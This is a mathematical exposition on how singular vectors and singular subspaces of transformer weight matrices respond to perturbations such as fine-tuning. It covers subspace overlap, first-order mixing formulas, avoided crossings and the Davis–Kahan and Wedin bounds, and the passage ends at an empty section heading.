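# Stability of singular vectors and singular subspaces of neural network weights under perturbation

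## Weight matrices, singular vectors and how to measure whether a direction has moved

The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses a matrix as a ranked sum of simple parts. Each part has an input direction and an output direction, called singular vectors, and a number, called the singular value, that gives the strength of the connection between them. The weights of a neural network are matrices, so every trained network has many singular vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what computations a trained network performs, often interpret these vectors as features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the colour green in an image or the gender a pronoun should have.

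The reliability of that interpretation depends partly on how stable the vectors are. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) changes its weights a little, and an analyst who decomposes the matrices before and after may find that some direction has turned by forty degrees. The turn may mean that the model now computes something different, but it can also appear when almost nothing has changed, because for some matrices the decomposition determines only the plane or larger subspace that the directions span, not the individual directions.

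### Where the matrices sit in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of d numbers for each token. In GPT2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test case, d is 768. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It begins as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. Reading from the stream just means applying a linear map to it, and writing to it just means adding a vector. This description ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, most of which can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

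Attention layers consist of heads, which carry information from one token's vector to another's. Each head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and works in far fewer dimensions than the stream has, 64 in GPT2-small. Biases aside, the four matter only through two products:

- The QK matrix, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, decides where the head attends. The number xᵢᵀW_QK xⱼ is the score between tokens i and j, and a softmax (a function that turns scores into weights summing to one) converts it into attention.
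- The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, decides what the head copies. A token that attends to token j receives W_OV xⱼ, multiplied by the attention weight.

Both products are 768 × 768 in GPT2-small, but each has rank at most 64 and so at most 64 nonzero singular values. It is better to decompose the products than their factors, because the factors' singular vectors can change while the head's behavior stays the same. This can happen when W_O is replaced by W_O A and W_V by A⁻¹W_V, where A is any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, since A cancels in the product W_O W_V.

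The other kind of layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). One matrix, W_in, maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, typically 4d of them. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and a second matrix, W_out, maps the result back to the stream. Because of the nonlinearity, the two matrices can't be multiplied into one, so *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposes them separately, alongside the QK and OV matrices of every head.

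One reason to decompose a weight matrix is that the coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it accordingly, the model's behaviour is unchanged. A single coordinate is therefore a poor candidate for a feature. The SVD does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If R is the rotation, W_OV becomes R W_OV Rᵀ, its singular vectors rotate with the stream, and its singular values stay the same.

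The other reason is that whole heads look too coarse. Ahmad and colleagues report that "name mover" heads, which earlier work had described as having a single function, combine several overlapping subfunctions along different singular directions. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) match individual singular vectors in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that links images with text, to concepts such as shades of red. For MLPs, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats each input direction as a "detector" and its paired output direction as an "effector". The method's main advantage is that it takes less compute, since it doesn't require training a second network to extract features from the first. All of this work interprets individual singular vectors, so it needs those vectors to be well defined.

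### The decomposition, term by term

Any real matrix W of rank r has the form

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ > 0. The columns uᵢ of U, the left singular vectors, have length one and stand at right angles to each other in the output space. The columns vᵢ of V, the right singular vectors, do the same in the input space. Applied to an input x, the sum becomes

Wx = σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ + … + σᵣ(vᵣᵀx)uᵣ

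Each term takes the dot product of x with vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and adds that much of uᵢ to the output, so vᵢ is the reading direction and uᵢ is the writing direction. The terms don't interfere with each other, which is a large part of the appeal. (In papers that treat x as a row vector and write xW, such as those by Gentile and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues, u is the reading direction and v is the writing direction.) A QK matrix writes nothing to the residual stream. Each of its terms instead contributes σᵢ(uᵢᵀx)(vᵢᵀy) to the attention score, where x is the attending token's vector and y is the other token's vector. This contribution is large when x lies along uᵢ and y lies along vᵢ.

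W determines its singular values uniquely. When the non-zero singular values all differ, it also determines the corresponding singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, except that the signs of both can be flipped together, so *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) takes absolute values when comparing singular vectors.

### What happens when two singular values are equal

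Suppose σ₁ = σ₂ = σ. Put the two left vectors side by side in a matrix U₁ = [u₁ u₂] and the two right vectors in V₁ = [v₁ v₂]. Together the two terms come to σU₁V₁ᵀ. Now take any 2 × 2 rotation R. Since RRᵀ is the identity,

σU₁V₁ᵀ = σU₁RRᵀV₁ᵀ = σ(U₁R)(V₁R)ᵀ

The columns of U₁R are still orthonormal, as are those of V₁R. They are singular vectors of W just as valid as the old ones, and R could be a rotation by any angle. When k singular values are equal, the same argument works for every k × k orthogonal matrix. In the extreme case of the identity matrix, all the singular values are 1, and any orthonormal basis is a valid set of singular vectors.

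Here W determines the span of u₁ and u₂, the span of v₁ and v₂, and the map between the two planes, because U₁V₁ᵀ is the same for every choice of basis. It does not determine the individual vectors. A software library returns one of infinitely many possible bases, depending on its algorithm and on rounding, so a label that an analyst attaches to v₁ alone reflects that arbitrary choice as much as it reflects the network.

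Trained weight matrices hardly ever have exactly equal singular values, but they do have nearly equal ones. When two singular values are close, a small change to the matrix can heavily mix their singular vectors, so the case of exact equality is a fair guide to what goes wrong.

There is also no general reason for a feature to be a line. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel, each of which takes two dimensions to track. The trained models' activations occupied about ten dimensions, with the processes in mutually orthogonal planes. It would make little sense to pick out a single line in one of those planes as the feature. This result concerns activations on synthetic data, however, and is not direct evidence about singular vectors of weights.

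### Comparing subspaces instead of vectors

Let W be a matrix from one version of a model and Ŵ the matching matrix from another. The difference E = Ŵ − W is the perturbation. The usual measure of its size is the spectral norm ‖E‖, the largest singular value of E, which is the greatest length E can give a unit vector. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, can be much larger. If E has exactly 64 singular values, all equal to 0.1, its spectral norm is 0.1 and its Frobenius norm is 0.8.

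The same-index cosine, |uᵢᵀûᵢ|, is the obvious measure of whether a direction has moved, but it can easily mislead because it matches the i-th singular vector of one matrix with the i-th of the other even when their order has changed. For example, suppose a small update changes two singular values from 5.01 and 5.00 to 5.00 and 5.01 without changing their vectors. The vectors swap ranks, and both same-index cosines drop from 1 to 0.

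Subspaces can be compared through their projectors, which don't depend on the choice of basis. If the k columns of U₁ are an orthonormal basis of a subspace, the projector is P = U₁U₁ᵀ, and Px is the point of the subspace closest to x. Replacing U₁ with U₁R, where R is a k × k orthogonal matrix, gives the same projector because U₁RRᵀU₁ᵀ = U₁U₁ᵀ. Two orthonormal bases give the same projector exactly when they span the same subspace.

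Principal angles then describe how two k-dimensional subspaces lie to each other. Pick one unit vector from each subspace so that the angle between them is as small as possible; that is the first principal angle. Then repeat, each time looking only at vectors perpendicular to those already picked, until there are k angles. Nobody has to run this search in practice. As Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, set out, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of the small k × k matrix U₁ᵀÛ₁. (For very small angles a formula based on sines is more accurate, because the cosine is almost flat near zero.)

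Subspace overlap condenses the list into one number, the mean squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k = ‖U₁ᵀÛ₁‖²_F / k = tr(PP̂)/k

The score is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are orthogonal. Yamagiwa and colleagues don't divide the sum by k, so their score runs from 0 to k. When the subspaces differ in size, *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) divides by the smaller dimension.

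A small example shows the difference this makes. Work in four dimensions with coordinate directions e₁ to e₄, and let the first model have u₁ = e₁ and u₂ = e₂. Suppose the second model has

û₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and û₂ = (e₂ − e₁)/√2

The plane spanned by the two vectors has not moved, even though both same-index cosines are 0.71, which corresponds to a 45-degree turn of each vector. U₁ᵀÛ₁ is a rotation matrix, so its singular values are both 1, the principal angles are both zero, and the overlap is 1.

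Suppose the second model had û₁ = (e₁ + e₃)/√2 and û₂ = (e₂ + e₄)/√2 instead. The same-index cosines are again both 0.71, but U₁ᵀÛ₁ now has 0.71 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, both principal angles are 45 degrees, and the overlap is 0.5. Half of the squared length of each new vector lies outside the old plane. The same-index cosines alone cannot distinguish this case from the previous one.

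Overlap also has a limitation: because it is an average, it can stay high when a single direction is lost. Two 64-dimensional subspaces that share 63 directions and are orthogonal in the last have an overlap of 0.98. The loss does show up in the largest principal angle, which is 90 degrees here. Classical perturbation theorems also bound this sort of quantity.

### How much overlap chance alone produces

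Two unrelated subspaces still overlap somewhat. If one is fixed and the other is oriented at random, the average of P̂ is k/d times the identity matrix, because no direction is special and the trace has to be k. Substituting this into the formula gives an expected overlap of k/d. For a head of GPT2-small, with k = 64 and d = 768, this is about 0.083.

Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a normal approximation for random subspaces, which with these dimensions gives the overlap a standard deviation of about 0.0017 around that value. An overlap of 0.09 would be some four standard deviations above chance. But they advise against using the formula as a strict significance test on trained weights. Even the pair of weight types whose scores came closest to the random distribution had a noticeably different spread.

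The overlap expected by chance grows with the subspace dimension k, so an overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the dimensions of the subspaces and of the stream. Two random 384-dimensional subspaces of the same 768-dimensional stream overlap by 0.5 on average. For two random single vectors, the average squared cosine is 1/768, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.04.

Overlap above chance is also weak evidence on its own. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces in a 5,120-dimensional space, where the chance level is 0.00078. Subspaces for a model's persona, fitted separately in medicine, code, finance and sports, overlap by 0.513 on average, about 657 times chance. The control subspaces also overlap far more than chance, by 0.801 for writing style and 0.455 for topic.

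### Has the model changed, or only the basis?

When a singular direction differs between two versions of a model, it may have left the subspace it shared with its neighbours or only turned within it. A low cosine between singular vectors of the same index is consistent with both. To distinguish them, one can group neighbouring singular values into a block and measure the principal angles between the corresponding subspaces in the two models. This works only if the block is well chosen. For example, a block that includes every direction in the space has an overlap of 1 with any other such block, so comparing them cannot show whether a direction has moved.

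An update can change the function a matrix computes even when the overlap is 1 on both the input and the output side. When two singular values are equal, their singular vectors can be rotated within their planes without changing the matrix, but only if the same rotation R acts on the left and right vectors. For example, if an update leaves both planes in place but rotates only the left vectors by 90 degrees, every principal angle is zero, but an input along v₁, which used to produce an output along u₁, now produces one along u₂. A difference can therefore be attributed to the choice of basis only after checking that the left and right vectors rotated together.

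## How a small change mixes singular vectors with close singular values

When two singular values are close but not equal, the matrix determines their individual singular vectors, but a small perturbation can rotate these vectors through a large angle within the plane they span. The angle depends on the gap between the singular values and on the size and form of the perturbation.

### The same perturbation with two different gaps

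Take W = diag(10, 9.9), the 2 × 2 matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 10 and 9.9, and its left and right singular vectors are both the coordinate directions e₁ and e₂. Add a perturbation with spectral norm 0.1, one per cent of the norm of W (the inner brackets are rows):

E = [[0, 0.1], [0.1, 0]]

The new matrix Ŵ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so its singular vectors are just its eigenvectors. To find them, rotate the axes by an angle θ until the off-diagonal entry disappears. If the matrix has a and b on its diagonal and c off it, the off-diagonal entry after the rotation is c cos 2θ − ½(a − b) sin 2θ. This is zero when

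tan 2θ = 2c/(a − b)

Here that gives tan 2θ = 2 · 0.1/0.1 = 2, so both singular vectors turn by about 31.7°. For W = diag(10, 5), the same E gives tan 2θ = 0.2/5 = 0.04, and the vectors turn by only 1.1°. The formula gives these angles for other gaps:

| Gap between the singular values | Turn caused by the same E |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1° |
| 1 | 5.7° |
| 0.5 | 10.9° |
| 0.2 | 22.5° |
| 0.1 | 31.7° |
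| 0.01 | 43.6° |

How far the vectors turn depends only on the ratio of c to the gap, so even a very small perturbation can turn the singular vectors of some matrices a long way. *Singular vectors under random perturbation* (2010) gives an example with singular values 1 + ε and 1 − ε, where a perturbation of about size ε turns the vectors by 45° however small ε is. Chen and Lee (2022), in *Spectral Algorithms I*, use a similar example and note that the two vectors together still span the same space.

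In the 31.7° example, the singular values change only slightly, from 10 and 9.9 to 10.06 and 9.84. In general, a perturbation of norm ε moves no singular value by more than ε, while the sensitivity of a singular vector depends on its gap, according to Netlib's *Conditioning* (2000), a reference page on numerical linear algebra. The outputs also barely change. For an input x of length one, Wx and Ŵx differ by at most 0.1, and both have a length of about 10. An analyst who had labelled u₁ as a feature would therefore find that it had turned by 32°, even though the matrix computes almost the same function.

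### The first-order formula

A weight matrix has many singular values, and any two of its singular vectors can mix. For a small E, one formula covers all the pairs. Let

Fⱼᵢ = uⱼᵀEvᵢ

which measures how strongly E connects the i-th input direction to the j-th output direction. Write each new vector as the old one plus small amounts of the others:

ûᵢ ≈ uᵢ + Σ aⱼᵢuⱼ and v̂ᵢ ≈ vᵢ + Σ bⱼᵢvⱼ, summing over j ≠ i

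The new vectors have to satisfy Ŵv̂ᵢ = σ̂ᵢûᵢ and Ŵᵀûᵢ = σ̂ᵢv̂ᵢ. Take the dot product of the first equation with uⱼ and of the second with vⱼ, then drop every product of two small quantities. Two linear equations remain:

σᵢaⱼᵢ − σⱼbⱼᵢ = Fⱼᵢ

σᵢbⱼᵢ − σⱼaⱼᵢ = Fᵢⱼ

Solving them gives the amount of uⱼ that enters uᵢ:

aⱼᵢ = (σᵢFⱼᵢ + σⱼFᵢⱼ)/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²)

The amount of vⱼ that enters vᵢ, bⱼᵢ, is the same expression with Fⱼᵢ and Fᵢⱼ swapped.

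Okša (2007) derived this result in *Correction of Errors in the First-Order Perturbation Expansions of Singular Vectors* to correct a 2001 textbook by G. W. Stewart, which has a minus sign where the plus belongs. With the minus sign, the formula would give a turn of 0.3° for diag(10, 9.9) and the E above, but the true turn is 31.7°.

The denominator also appears in gradients taken through the decomposition. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.linalg.svd*, gradients computed from U or V depend on 1/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²), so they are unstable when two singular values are close. Gradients of the singular values alone are always stable.

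If σⱼ is zero, the formula reduces to Fⱼᵢ/σᵢ. This case matters for attention heads because the low rank of a GPT2-small head's OV matrix leaves at least 704 output directions with singular value zero. If σᵢ is small, a perturbation can add components along all of these directions to its singular vector, even if σᵢ is well separated from the other nonzero singular values.

The formula is reliable only when the amounts it gives are small. For diag(10, 5) it gives 0.1/5 = 0.02 radians, or 1.1°, which matches the exact answer. For diag(10, 9.9) it gives equal parts of u₁ and u₂, a turn of 45°. The heavy mixing is correct, but the angle is wrong.

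### A small gap permits rotation but does not force it

The formula becomes easier to interpret after splitting F into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. For one pair of indices, let

S = (Fⱼᵢ + Fᵢⱼ)/2 and K = (Fⱼᵢ − Fᵢⱼ)/2

Substituting Fⱼᵢ = S + K and Fᵢⱼ = S − K, and cancelling, gives

aⱼᵢ = S/(σᵢ − σⱼ) + K/(σᵢ + σⱼ)

bⱼᵢ = S/(σᵢ − σⱼ) − K/(σᵢ + σⱼ)

The symmetric part is divided by the gap between the two singular values, while the antisymmetric part is divided by their sum, which is large unless both values are close to zero.

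To see the difference, go back to W = diag(10, 9.9) and change one sign in E:

E = [[0, 0.1], [−0.1, 0]]

The spectral norm is still 0.1 and the gap is still 0.1, but now S = 0 and K has size 0.1. The vectors turn by 0.1/19.9 radians, about 0.3°, instead of 31.7°. Knowing the gap and the norm of the perturbation is therefore not enough to say how far a vector has turned. (Symmetry here refers to F, which expresses E in the basis of singular vectors. An update that looks symmetric in the coordinates of the residual stream need not have a symmetric F.)

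The two parts also turn the left and right vectors differently. S adds the same amount to aⱼᵢ and bⱼᵢ, so it turns uᵢ and vᵢ together, while K turns them in opposite directions. When a small perturbation turns the vectors by a large angle because of a small gap, the left and right vectors therefore turn together by almost the same angle, and the map between the two planes hardly changes. If they have turned by very different angles within their planes, a small gap is a poor explanation, because the difference aⱼᵢ − bⱼᵢ is 2K/(σᵢ + σⱼ), which can only be large if the perturbation is comparable in size to the singular values themselves.

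Choy (2026), in *Training Without Orthogonalization, Inference With SVD*, uses the same pair of equations to study the product UVᵀ in networks that predict 3D rotations. Choy finds that the first-order change in this product depends only on the antisymmetric part, with sᵢ + sⱼ in the denominator, so a small gap alone does not make it unstable.

Some perturbations turn nothing at all. Suppose E = −0.1W, so that every weight shrinks by ten per cent. Then

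Ŵ = 0.9W = U(0.9Σ)Vᵀ

and the singular vectors are exactly those of W. For diag(10, 9.9) this E has norm 1, ten times the norm of the perturbation that turned the vectors by 31.7°, and ten times the gap. F is diagonal in this case, so every Fⱼᵢ with j ≠ i is zero. Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights by the same fraction at each step, has this form, so by itself it changes a matrix's norm without turning any singular vector. More generally, any E of the form Σ cᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ changes only the strengths, though it may change their order.

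### Why mixing inside a block cancels

The formula also shows why a singular subspace can stay fixed while the singular vectors within it rotate. Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the denominator but leaves the numerator unchanged, so aᵢⱼ = −aⱼᵢ. If uᵢ and uⱼ belong to the same block, the uⱼ component added to uᵢ and the uᵢ component added to uⱼ therefore cancel in the projector UₖUₖᵀ, where the columns of Uₖ are the block's left singular vectors. Only pairs with one vector inside the block and one outside can move the subspace, so only the gaps between singular values inside the block and those outside it matter.

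Suppose W = diag(10, 9.9, 5) and E has 0.1 in every off-diagonal position. Adding E to W turns the first two singular vectors by about 32°, but it tilts the plane they span by only about 1.6°, because their singular values are 5 and 4.9 away from the third. When the individual vectors for a cluster of close singular values are too sensitive, Netlib suggests computing a basis for the whole singular subspace.

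### An estimate for random perturbations

In the 2 × 2 examples, E is chosen to mix one particular pair of singular vectors as much as possible. Noise spreads its effect over all pairs, so only a small part of it falls on any one pair.

Let W be an n × n matrix whose singular values are evenly spaced δ apart, and let E have independent normally distributed entries with standard deviation s. Rotating E does not change its distribution, so UᵀEV has the same distribution as E, a fact that *Singular Vector Perturbation under Gaussian Noise* (2012) uses in its proof. Every Fⱼᵢ therefore has standard deviation s, whatever the singular vectors of W are, and S has standard deviation s/√2.

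A neighbour k places away has a gap of kδ, so on average it contributes s²/(2k²δ²) to the squared length of what enters uᵢ. There are neighbours on both sides, and the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so the total is about

(s²/δ²) · π²/6 ≈ 1.6 s²/δ²

The antisymmetric part adds little except for the smallest singular values. The singular vector should therefore stay close to its old direction when δ is well above s. When δ = 10s, it typically turns by about 7°.

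This condition is much milder than requiring the gap to exceed ‖E‖. The largest singular value of a large random n × n matrix is close to 2s√n, so s is roughly ‖E‖/(2√n), or ‖E‖/55 for n = 768. If s = 0.01 and the spacing is 0.1, then ‖E‖ is about 0.55, more than five times the spacing, but a vector turns by only about 7°. A symmetric perturbation with the same norm that acted on just one neighbouring pair would turn both vectors by about 42°.

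All this is only an estimate, because it uses the first-order formula even though ‖E‖ exceeds the gaps. Theorems on random noise exist, but they need other assumptions, such as low rank. Results on a closely related problem suggest that the estimate has the right scale. *On a Rosenzweig-Porter-type model* (2026) analyses a diagonal N × N matrix with fixed eigenvalues between −2 and 2, plus λ times a random matrix with a spectrum of the same width, so each entry of the noise has size about λ/√N. An eigenvector of the sum can be localised, meaning that it is essentially a combination of a few of the diagonal matrix's eigenvectors, or it can spread over many.

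When λ is well above N^(−1/2) and well below N^(−1/6), the same matrix has both localised and spread-out eigenvectors. The localised ones have eigenvalues within about 1/(Nλ²) of the ends of the spectrum. The eigenvalues in this example thin out towards the ends, so neighbours at a distance κ from an end are roughly 1/(N√κ) apart. This spacing equals the size of a noise entry, λ/√N, when κ = 1/(Nλ²), which is the same boundary. So up to constants, eigenvectors stay localised where the spacing exceeds the size of one noise entry, as the estimate predicts. *Eigenvectors under a generic perturbation* (2016) also finds localised, intermediate or fully spread eigenvectors, depending on the strength of the noise.

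Both papers deal with eigenvectors of symmetric or Hermitian matrices, so they support the estimate for singular vectors only by analogy. A bigger concern for neural networks is that a fine-tuning update comes from gradients on particular data, so it may not spread evenly over all pairs of singular vectors. The estimate is more useful as a baseline for how far a vector would turn if the update were just noise of the same size.

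### What happens when two singular values approach each other

Training changes a matrix gradually, and two singular values may drift towards each other along the way. The simplest example is the path

W(t) = [[1 + t, ε], [ε, 1 − t]]

where ε is a small positive constant and t falls from 0.1 to −0.1. If ε were zero, the singular values would be 1 + t and 1 − t. They would cross at t = 0, each keeping its own vector. With ε above zero, they are

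1 ± √(t² + ε²)

and never come closer than 2ε. The angle θ between the top singular vector and e₁ satisfies tan 2θ = ε/t. For ε = 0.01 the path looks like this:

| t | Singular values | Angle between the top vector and e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.100 and 0.900 | 2.9° |
| 0.01 | 1.014 and 0.986 | 22.5° |
| 0 | 1.010 and 0.990 | 45° |
| −0.01 | 1.014 and 0.986 | 67.5° |
| −0.1 | 1.100 and 0.900 | 87.1° |

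The singular values approach each other but separate again without meeting, which is called an avoided crossing. Meanwhile, the top singular vector turns from near e₁ to near e₂, and half of this right-angle turn happens between t = 0.01 and t = −0.01. Someone who saved the matrix only at the two ends would see that the vectors had swapped ranks but could not tell whether the singular values had crossed.

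The current gap g and the smallest gap on the path, 2ε, determine the mixing at any moment, since sin 2θ = 2ε/g before the closest approach. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) applies this 2 × 2 model to neural network training, though to a matrix of recent parameter updates rather than the weights. There too, the smallest gap is twice the off-diagonal coupling, and the leading directions exchange roles around that point. They turn faster when the coupling is weaker, because they mix over a narrower region.

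Crossings are rare because they require two conditions to hold at once, while moving along a path adjusts only one number. In the example, the two singular values are equal only if t = 0 and ε = 0. Trefethen (2026), in *Eigenvalue Repulsion*, gives the general version for symmetric matrices. The 2 × 2 symmetric matrices form a three-dimensional space, but those with equal eigenvalues form only a line in it, and a typical curve in three dimensions misses a given line. The exceptions are paths with some special symmetry.

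*Cusp bifurcations* (Lessard and Pugliese, 2024) reviews the result that the real n × n matrices with a repeated singular value form a set of dimension n² − 2, so a typical path of matrices misses them. If the singular values stay distinct along a smooth path, they and their singular vectors can also vary smoothly. However, the path may well pass through a matrix with a singular value of zero, and that value must then become negative to keep everything smooth. A standard SVD routine instead returns a positive value and reverses one vector of the pair.

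Choy writes that crossings are inevitable during training and make UVᵀ jump. The counting argument contradicts the first claim for typical paths. The second claim conflicts with Choy's own formula, in which the denominators are sums, not differences. That claim also fails in the example above, where W(t) is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so U = V and UVᵀ is the identity at every t, even as the individual vectors turn through nearly 90°.

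Some evidence suggests that singular values of real weight matrices do repel each other in this way. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, describe weight updates as a random motion of the matrix, and the theory of such motion contains a term that pushes close eigenvalues apart. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derive a similar equation for singular values, with a repulsion that grows as 1/(σₖ² − σⱼ²). They assume noise of equal strength in all directions, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. When they tested the equation on one layer of an MLP, their forecasts for the top eight singular values followed the true ones until about batch 300 of 800, then began to deviate.

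The most direct measurement comes from Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*. They trained a small transformer with about 210,000 parameters and examined the key matrix W_K in its first layer. At initialisation, after 1,000 steps and after 5,000 steps, the distances between neighbouring squared singular values, rescaled to an average of one, agreed well with the distribution

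P(x) = (π/2) x exp(−πx²/4)

which is zero at x = 0. Under this distribution, fewer than one per cent of the distances are below a tenth of the average, compared with almost ten per cent for values placed independently at random.

Singular values are thus nearly equal less often than they would be if placed at random, at least in this small model. But the repulsion acts on the scale of the average spacing, and large matrices have many singular values in a limited range. If a 768 × 768 matrix has singular values spread evenly between 0 and 10, neighbours are only 0.013 apart, and a symmetric coupling of 0.01 between two neighbours turns both vectors by about 28°.

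## What the Davis–Kahan and Wedin theorems guarantee

The angles calculated so far are for particular perturbations. If we know only the norm of a perturbation, such as a fine-tuning update, we need a bound that holds for every perturbation with that norm. Weyl's inequality gives such a bound for singular values. The Davis–Kahan theorem gives one for subspaces spanned by eigenvectors of symmetric matrices, and Wedin's theorem extends it to singular subspaces.

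### Singular values move by at most ‖E‖

The earlier rule that no singular value moves by more than the norm of the perturbation is Weyl's inequality:

|σ̂ᵢ − σᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖

The bound for the largest singular value follows from the triangle inequality. Since σ̂₁ is the greatest length of Ŵx over all unit vectors x, and ‖Ŵx‖ ≤ ‖Wx‖ + ‖Ex‖ ≤ σ₁ + ‖E‖ for every such x, we have σ̂₁ ≤ σ₁ + ‖E‖. Exchanging W and Ŵ gives the other direction. A similar argument, with x restricted to suitable subspaces, covers the remaining singular values.

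Wang (2024), in *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations*, also states Mirsky's theorem, which extends this to other norms and likewise requires no gap between singular values. In the Frobenius norm, the squared shifts of the singular values add up to at most ‖E‖²_F. An update with spectral norm 0.1 and Frobenius norm 0.8 can therefore shift at most 64 singular values by the full 0.1.

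### The Davis–Kahan theorem

In 1970 Davis and Kahan bounded how far a subspace spanned by eigenvectors can rotate when a symmetric matrix is perturbed. Let W and E be symmetric, and let the columns of U₁ be the eigenvectors for a chosen block of W's eigenvalues. The columns of Û₁ are the matching eigenvectors of Ŵ = W + E, and those of Û₂ are the remaining eigenvectors of Ŵ.

A unit vector x in the old subspace generally has a part outside the new one. That part has length ‖Û₂ᵀx‖, which is the sine of the angle between x and the new subspace. The largest such sine is the norm of X = Û₂ᵀU₁, so

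‖X‖ = sin θ

where θ is the largest principal angle between the two subspaces.

Suppose that the block's eigenvalues in W all lie in an interval [a, b], and that every eigenvalue of Ŵ outside the block is at least δ away from this interval. Then

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ

The proof in *Notes on matrix perturbation and Davis-Kahan sin(Θ) theorem* multiplies E by the old block on one side and the new complement on the other. Let Λ₁ be the diagonal matrix of the block's old eigenvalues and Λ̂₂ that of the new eigenvalues outside it. Since WU₁ = U₁Λ₁ and Û₂ᵀŴ = Λ̂₂Û₂ᵀ,

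Û₂ᵀEU₁ = Û₂ᵀŴU₁ − Û₂ᵀWU₁ = Λ̂₂X − XΛ₁

Entry by entry, this means

ûⱼᵀEuᵢ = (λ̂ⱼ − λᵢ)Xⱼᵢ

So each entry of X is a coupling divided by a difference of eigenvalues, much as in the first-order formula, but this equation is exact because it uses one vector and one eigenvalue from each matrix.

It remains to pass from the entries to the norm. Subtract the midpoint c = (a + b)/2 from all the eigenvalues, which leaves Λ̂₂X − XΛ₁ unchanged. With r = (b − a)/2, the matrix Λ₁ − cI has norm at most r, while Λ̂₂ − cI stretches every vector by a factor of at least r + δ. Therefore

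‖Û₂ᵀEU₁‖ ≥ (r + δ)‖X‖ − r‖X‖ = δ‖X‖

Dividing by δ gives sin θ ≤ ‖Û₂ᵀEU₁‖/δ, and the numerator is at most ‖E‖.

The same proof works if the block's eigenvalues lie outside an interval and the others lie inside it. According to *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025), if the two sets interleave in a more complicated way, the bound becomes (π/2)‖E‖/δ, and no smaller constant works in general.

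The separation δ involves eigenvalues of both matrices. If only those of W are available, Weyl's inequality can fill in the rest. Take the top k eigenvalues as the block and let g be the gap below it. The next eigenvalue can rise by at most ‖E‖, so δ ≥ g − ‖E‖ and

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/(g − ‖E‖)

provided that ‖E‖ < g. Since a sine never exceeds 1, this is informative only if ‖E‖ is less than half the gap. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, use the simpler but weaker form sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/g, which has the same threshold.

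The earlier 2 × 2 examples show how these versions differ. For diag(10, 5) and a symmetric coupling of 0.1, the gap version gives a bound of 0.1/4.9, or 1.2°, and the true turn is 1.1°. For diag(10, 9.9), the gap equals ‖E‖, so the same version gives no bound. The second eigenvalue of the new matrix is 9.84, so δ is about 0.16 and the version that uses δ gives a bound of 38°. The true turn is 31.7°. When both matrices are available, it is therefore better to use both sets of eigenvalues.

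### From symmetric matrices to weight matrices

Weight matrices are rarely symmetric and often not square. To apply the theorem to them, put W and its transpose off the diagonal of a larger matrix:

H = [[0, W], [Wᵀ, 0]]

H is symmetric. Multiplying it by the stacked vector (uᵢ, vᵢ) gives (Wvᵢ, Wᵀuᵢ) = σᵢ(uᵢ, vᵢ), and multiplying it by (uᵢ, −vᵢ) gives −σᵢ(uᵢ, −vᵢ). The eigenvalues of H are therefore σᵢ and −σᵢ, plus zeros if W is not square. Replacing W with Ŵ adds the matrix [[0, E], [Eᵀ, 0]] to H, and the norm of this matrix is also ‖E‖.

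Now take the block of eigenvalues ±σ₁, …, ±σₖ. The vectors (uᵢ, vᵢ) and (uᵢ, −vᵢ) together span (uᵢ, 0) and (0, vᵢ), so the block's subspace consists of the left singular subspace in the upper coordinates and the right one in the lower coordinates. Its principal angles are those of the left subspace together with those of the right. The block's eigenvalues have size at least σₖ, and the perturbed eigenvalues outside it have size at most σ̂ₖ₊₁. If σₖ > σ̂ₖ₊₁, the Davis–Kahan theorem gives

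sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/(σₖ − σ̂ₖ₊₁)

for both the left and the right subspace. This is the spectral-norm case of the theorem that Wedin, in *Perturbation bounds in connection with singular value decomposition*, published in 1972. A sharper form has max(‖EV₁‖, ‖EᵀU₁‖) as its numerator, so the perturbation counts only through what it does to the block's own input and output directions.

If a block has other singular values both above and below it, the interval condition fails for H and the version with π/2 applies. If W is not square or has low rank, the separation must also include the distance to zero, because zero is then next to the smallest nonzero singular values.

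### A cluster of three singular values

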